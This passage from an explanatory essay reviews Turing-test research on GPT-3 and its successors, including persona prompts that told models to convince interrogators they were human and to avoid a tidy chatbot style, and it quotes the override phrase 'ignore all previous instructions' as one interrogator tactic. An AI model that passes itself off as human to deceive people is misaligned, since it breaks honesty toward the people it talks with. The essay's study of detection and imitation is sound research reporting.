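Prompting helps GPT-3 less against an interrogator. Cammarata and Branwen wrote their prompts after seeing which questions caused trouble, whereas a contestant in a Turing test has to prepare before the interrogator asks anything. Examples of nonsense questions in a prompt protect against nonsense questions, but the interrogator can then move on to furniture, eclipses or a book that both contestants claim to have read, and GPT-3's prompt had room for only a few examples.

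Marcus and Davis expected the objection and supplied an example themselves. When they put their grape juice story into a multiple-choice question, with an introduction explaining that some actions have serious consequences while others are perfectly fine, GPT-3 correctly answered that the mixture was safe. They argued that nobody can know in advance which wording will produce the right answer. This doesn't prove that GPT-3 lacked the knowledge, because people also do better on clearer questions. It is a much stronger argument about the Turing test, where the interrogator chooses the wording and has no reason to keep rephrasing a question until the answer is right.

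*A one-question Turing test for GPT-3* shows how much a better prompt could improve GPT-3's answers. Its writer had received a text message from a scammer, wondered whether it came from a bot, and asked the sender what food they would use to prop a book open, and why. The writer's partner, Jess, had answered "a banana", which is long, thin, heavy enough to hold the pages and unlikely to stain them. Rosie Campbell of OpenAI then asked GPT-3 the question with three different prompts.

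With the bare question, GPT-3 also suggested a banana, because "It is very brown", and ravioli, because it would be hard to turn the page. When the prompt presented the question as part of a chat between friends, the answers sounded much more like a person's, with laughter and remarks such as "I love this question", but they still included pancakes, because a stack of pancakes looks like a stack of books. The last prompt described friends asking each other silly questions at a party. GPT-3 then said that a banana was long and sturdy, and recommended a cucumber for being long and green. The better prompts improved the style of its answers more than the reasoning.

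Some readers of the post disagreed with its conclusion. One wrote a different prompt and got an excellent answer, a can of food, on the first attempt. Another argued that the model predicts a stupid continuation when the prompt looks stupid. This reader had never seen it fail to produce a really good answer, at least among its top ten, when someone had put real effort into the prompt. But an interrogator sees only one answer, and a model with one good answer in every batch of ten could still give a bad one nine times out of ten.

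### The test that nobody ran

Nobody seems to have published a controlled Turing test of the 2020 version of GPT-3, in which interrogators questioned both the model and human partners. OpenAI restricted access to the model at first, and the company had newer models by the time researchers were running large online tests in 2023.

Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022) came fairly close in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a preprint they later revised and extended. They collected 24-message conversations between two people, two machines, or one of each. Separate judges then read extracts and said whether each speaker was human. The GPT-3 models were text-davinci-002, which Davis and Marcus tested in 2022, and the smaller text-curie-001. Meta's chatbot Blenderbot and an early ChatGPT also took part, but the original GPT-3 did not.

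The judges recognised the people as people 66% of the time and the machines as machines 47% of the time, an average of about 57%. This was a reading test, because the judges read conversations but could not ask questions.

The original model may have appeared in another of the experiments, on word association. Zhang and colleagues list one model there as "davinci", OpenAI's name for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Judges saw a cue word and a one-word response. They identified davinci's words as a machine's 41% of the time and people's words as a person's 58% of the time, so on average they did no better than chance. This is unsurprising, because a single word gives a judge almost no evidence.

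Zhang and colleagues also built a phone app that let judges question a person and a machine at the same time. The machine was GPT-3.5-turbo, a chat model from 2023, and the judges were right in all ten games. In three of them the human was pretending to be an AI, so only seven were ordinary Turing tests. Seven correct judgements out of seven are consistent with a true accuracy as low as 65%. The games averaged only two or three questions, and some clues had little to do with intelligence. The people typed on phones, while the model's replies differed from theirs in length and timing, and the model sometimes said outright that it was an AI. In one game the judge asked both partners for a project they had done with AI. The machine wrote a sentence about analysing complex neural data, and the human typed "Object recognition".

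The judges who asked questions made no mistakes, while those who only read text from similar models had done little better than chance. The comparison is rough because the models, judges and topics all differed, but the gap is in the direction we would expect from Turing's argument for live questions.

By September 2025, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues had extended the conversation task to 510 conversations and nine AI models. They also recruited 33 AI experts, who recognised the machines' answers more often than other judges did. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in October 2026 as *Turing-like tests for language and vision*. It covers 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges, across three language tasks and three vision tasks. The researchers call the tests "Turing-like" because they differ from the test Turing described.

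The nearest result with live questions and a proper human baseline comes from Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* They put a two-party test on a public website, where each interrogator had five minutes with one partner. After exclusions they had 4,730 games, 793 of them with a human partner. These are the results for the best GPT-3.5 prompt and the main comparisons:

| Partner | Games | Share in which the interrogator said "human" |
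|---|---|---|
| Human | 793 | 66% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 855 | 50% |
| ELIZA | 171 | 22% |
| GPT-3.5, best prompt | 79 | 20% |

GPT-3.5, a successor of GPT-3 and the model behind the first ChatGPT, was judged human about as often as a program from the 1960s. The gap between 20% and 22% is too small to be meaningful with so few games, but both rates are far below the 66% for humans. At these rates, an interrogator who met people and GPT-3.5 equally often would be right 73% of the time, compared with 52% for OpenAI's raters reading GPT-3's news articles.

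GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 whenever the researchers gave both models the same prompt, so the prompt does not explain the difference between them. The best GPT-4 prompt, which Jones and Bergen called Dragon, described a sassy young person who types fast, spells badly, swears a little and readily admits to not knowing things. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human in half of its games with Dragon. They judged GPT-3.5 human in 14% of its games with the same prompt, though it played only 28.

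GPT-3.5's result is an imperfect guide to how the 2020 model would have done. The older model was less coherent, so it should have made more mistakes. But OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 to be a polite and helpful assistant, which made it harder for the program to pass as a stranger on the internet. The original GPT-3 didn't have this training and would have taken its tone from the prompt. It might have scored above 20% in a short exchange of pleasantries, but would probably have scored below that with an interrogator like Lacker.

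### The first pass in a three-party test

GPT-4's 50% was still well below the human score. A machine first passed a controlled three-party test in experiments that Jones and Bergen released in 2025 and published in *PNAS* in May 2026.

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at their university and 158 people from Prolific, a site that supplies paid participants. Each played eight games, four as the interrogator and four as the human partner. The interrogator started two conversations side by side, one with a human and one with a machine, and had five minutes to decide which was the human. Messages could not exceed 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to their length so that their speed would not give it away. The experiment produced 1,023 games.

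They gave the models one of two prompts. The basic one told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona prompt added a character, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Both prompts included the rules, recent news and things that the human witnesses would know, such as the current psychology courses. The win rates, the shares of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human, were as follows:

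| Machine | All games | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 21% | 17% | 25% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona beat the real human in both groups by a statistically significant margin. Llama with the persona did about as well as the humans. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not reliably beat ELIZA in either group, even though it came out five years after GPT-3.

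Since the persona makes so much difference, one could say that its writers passed the test. Jones and Bergen answer that ELIZA's behavior also comes from instructions a person wrote, and that further training could build the same manner into a model without any prompt. They tried five prompts with seven models in an exploratory study, selected the best, and then measured the win rate in new games. The *Guardian*'s editors and Porr had chosen among GPT-3's completions, but nobody chose among the model's replies in these games, so the win rate reflects the bad replies as well as the good ones.

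The weakness is that GPT-4.5 needed to be told what kind of person to play. The basic prompt stated the goal, but the model did not work out from it that a slangy, slightly ignorant stranger would be more convincing than a well-spoken one. Bergen told PsyPost that the models may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like" (Dolan 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). The human witnesses had no such coaching, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

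### What the interrogators asked

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games, asking about the witness's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences. Only 12% of the games included tests of knowledge and reasoning like those Turing had imagined and Lacker had given GPT-3. So GPT-3 would often have faced questions it could handle.

Small talk was popular but not very effective. Questions about the weather and about human experiences such as being in love were among the least useful, probably because the models' training text is full of people describing such things. The most accurate interrogators typed something strange, such as random letters or invented words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Lacker had similarly advised judges in 2020 to ask nonsense questions.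 Few interrogators used these tactics, and Jones and Bergen caution that the tactics themselves may not explain the accuracy, since people who think of them may be better interrogators anyway.

The students asked more questions about logic and mathematics than the Prolific workers, but they were also better at spotting the machines with all but one of the strategies, so their choice of questions does not explain their success. Another possible explanation is that the students had more in common with their human witnesses, including a campus and its lunch spots. Even so, most of them picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student.

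Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by how the witness wrote (27% of reasons) and how the conversation flowed (23%). Verdicts were most often right when they were based on how directly a witness dealt with questions or on something the witness didn't know. One interrogator identified the human as the one who "didn't know something that any AI should know". GPT-3 would have been easy to catch by that standard, because it named a president for the year 1600. The persona prompts of 2023 and 2025 steered models away from this mistake by having them play people with ordinary gaps in their knowledge.

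The evidence is mixed on whether experience helps people tell models from humans. In the 2023 games, people who knew more about language models were more accurate, and accuracy rose with the number of games a person had played. In the three-party games, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made a consistent difference. Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts for either study, so whether a trained interrogator could beat GPT-4.5 remains an open question.

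### Longer games

Because five minutes is short, the *PNAS* article includes a further experiment with a fixed limit of 15 minutes. Jones and Bergen recruited 205 new people from Prolific, who played 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. The median conversation with each witness had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before.

GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama 56%, so both still passed. Interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. The longer games may have helped the interrogators somewhat, however, as a comparison with the earlier Prolific group suggests:

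| Machine | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, replaced by GPT-5 | 76% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 65% | 56% |
| ELIZA | 27% | 17% |

The drop in the top row could be due to the change of model. Llama and ELIZA did not change, and each lost about ten points. Either drop could easily be chance, but both together are less likely to be. The participants were also different, and they played later. If more time does help the questioners, Jones and Bergen suggest that tests lasting an hour or several hours might be harder to pass.

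Temtsin and colleagues, who revised their study in August 2026, reached the opposite conclusion about an older model, GPT-4-Turbo. Their interrogators had unlimited time and almost never mistook it for the human. The researchers argue that earlier claims of a pass relied on tests that did not follow Turing's instructions, and that their own test, which did, showed that the model fails.

The length of the games probably doesn't account for the disagreement, since Temtsin and colleagues' interrogators took nearly 15 minutes on average, the length of the games in which GPT-5 and Llama passed. The models matter more. GPT-4o, a close relative of GPT-4-Turbo, won only 21% of its five-minute games when Jones and Bergen gave it the basic prompt. The format matters too, since GPT-4 with a persona passed for human 54% of the time in one of Jones and Bergen's two-party tests, which are easier for the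 machine. GPT-4-Turbo's failure is little evidence about GPT-4.5 with a good persona, and GPT-4.5's pass can't be credited to earlier models. Both results weaken the claim that GPT-3 had passed in 2020, because GPT-4-Turbo was a far stronger model than GPT-3.

### A short chat and a traceable text

GPT-3 did well when people could only read its articles, but badly when Lacker questioned it. GPT-4.5, by contrast, passes as human in chat even when people question it, but recent detectors can identify most of the finished prose that current models write as AI-generated.

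The machines in Jones and Bergen's games wrote at most four replies of 300 characters each, or about 200 words in total, which is the length of one news article in OpenAI's quiz. The persona also included an instruction to avoid the formal, tidy style by which people recognise a chatbot. Russell and colleagues' experts usually caught a model that had been instructed to hide its habits, but they had an article of up to 1,000 words to search, which gave them much more to go on than four short replies.

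Software may be better than people at telling machines from humans, even with only a few lines of chat. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on single sentences from their conversations. It correctly identified 65% of the human sentences and 67% of the machine ones, whereas the human judges, who saw whole exchanges, averaged 57%. Blenderbot, the chatbot that people found hardest to spot, was the easiest for the software. Ippolito and colleagues had found the same reversal with GPT-2. But when Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on one machine's sentences and tested it on another's, it did slightly worse than the human judges.

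A machine can pass the Turing test with text that a program could identify as machine-written, because Turing asked only about a human interrogator. Jones and Bergen have published the transcripts of all their games, so anyone can run a detector on GPT-4.5's messages to see whether it flags them.
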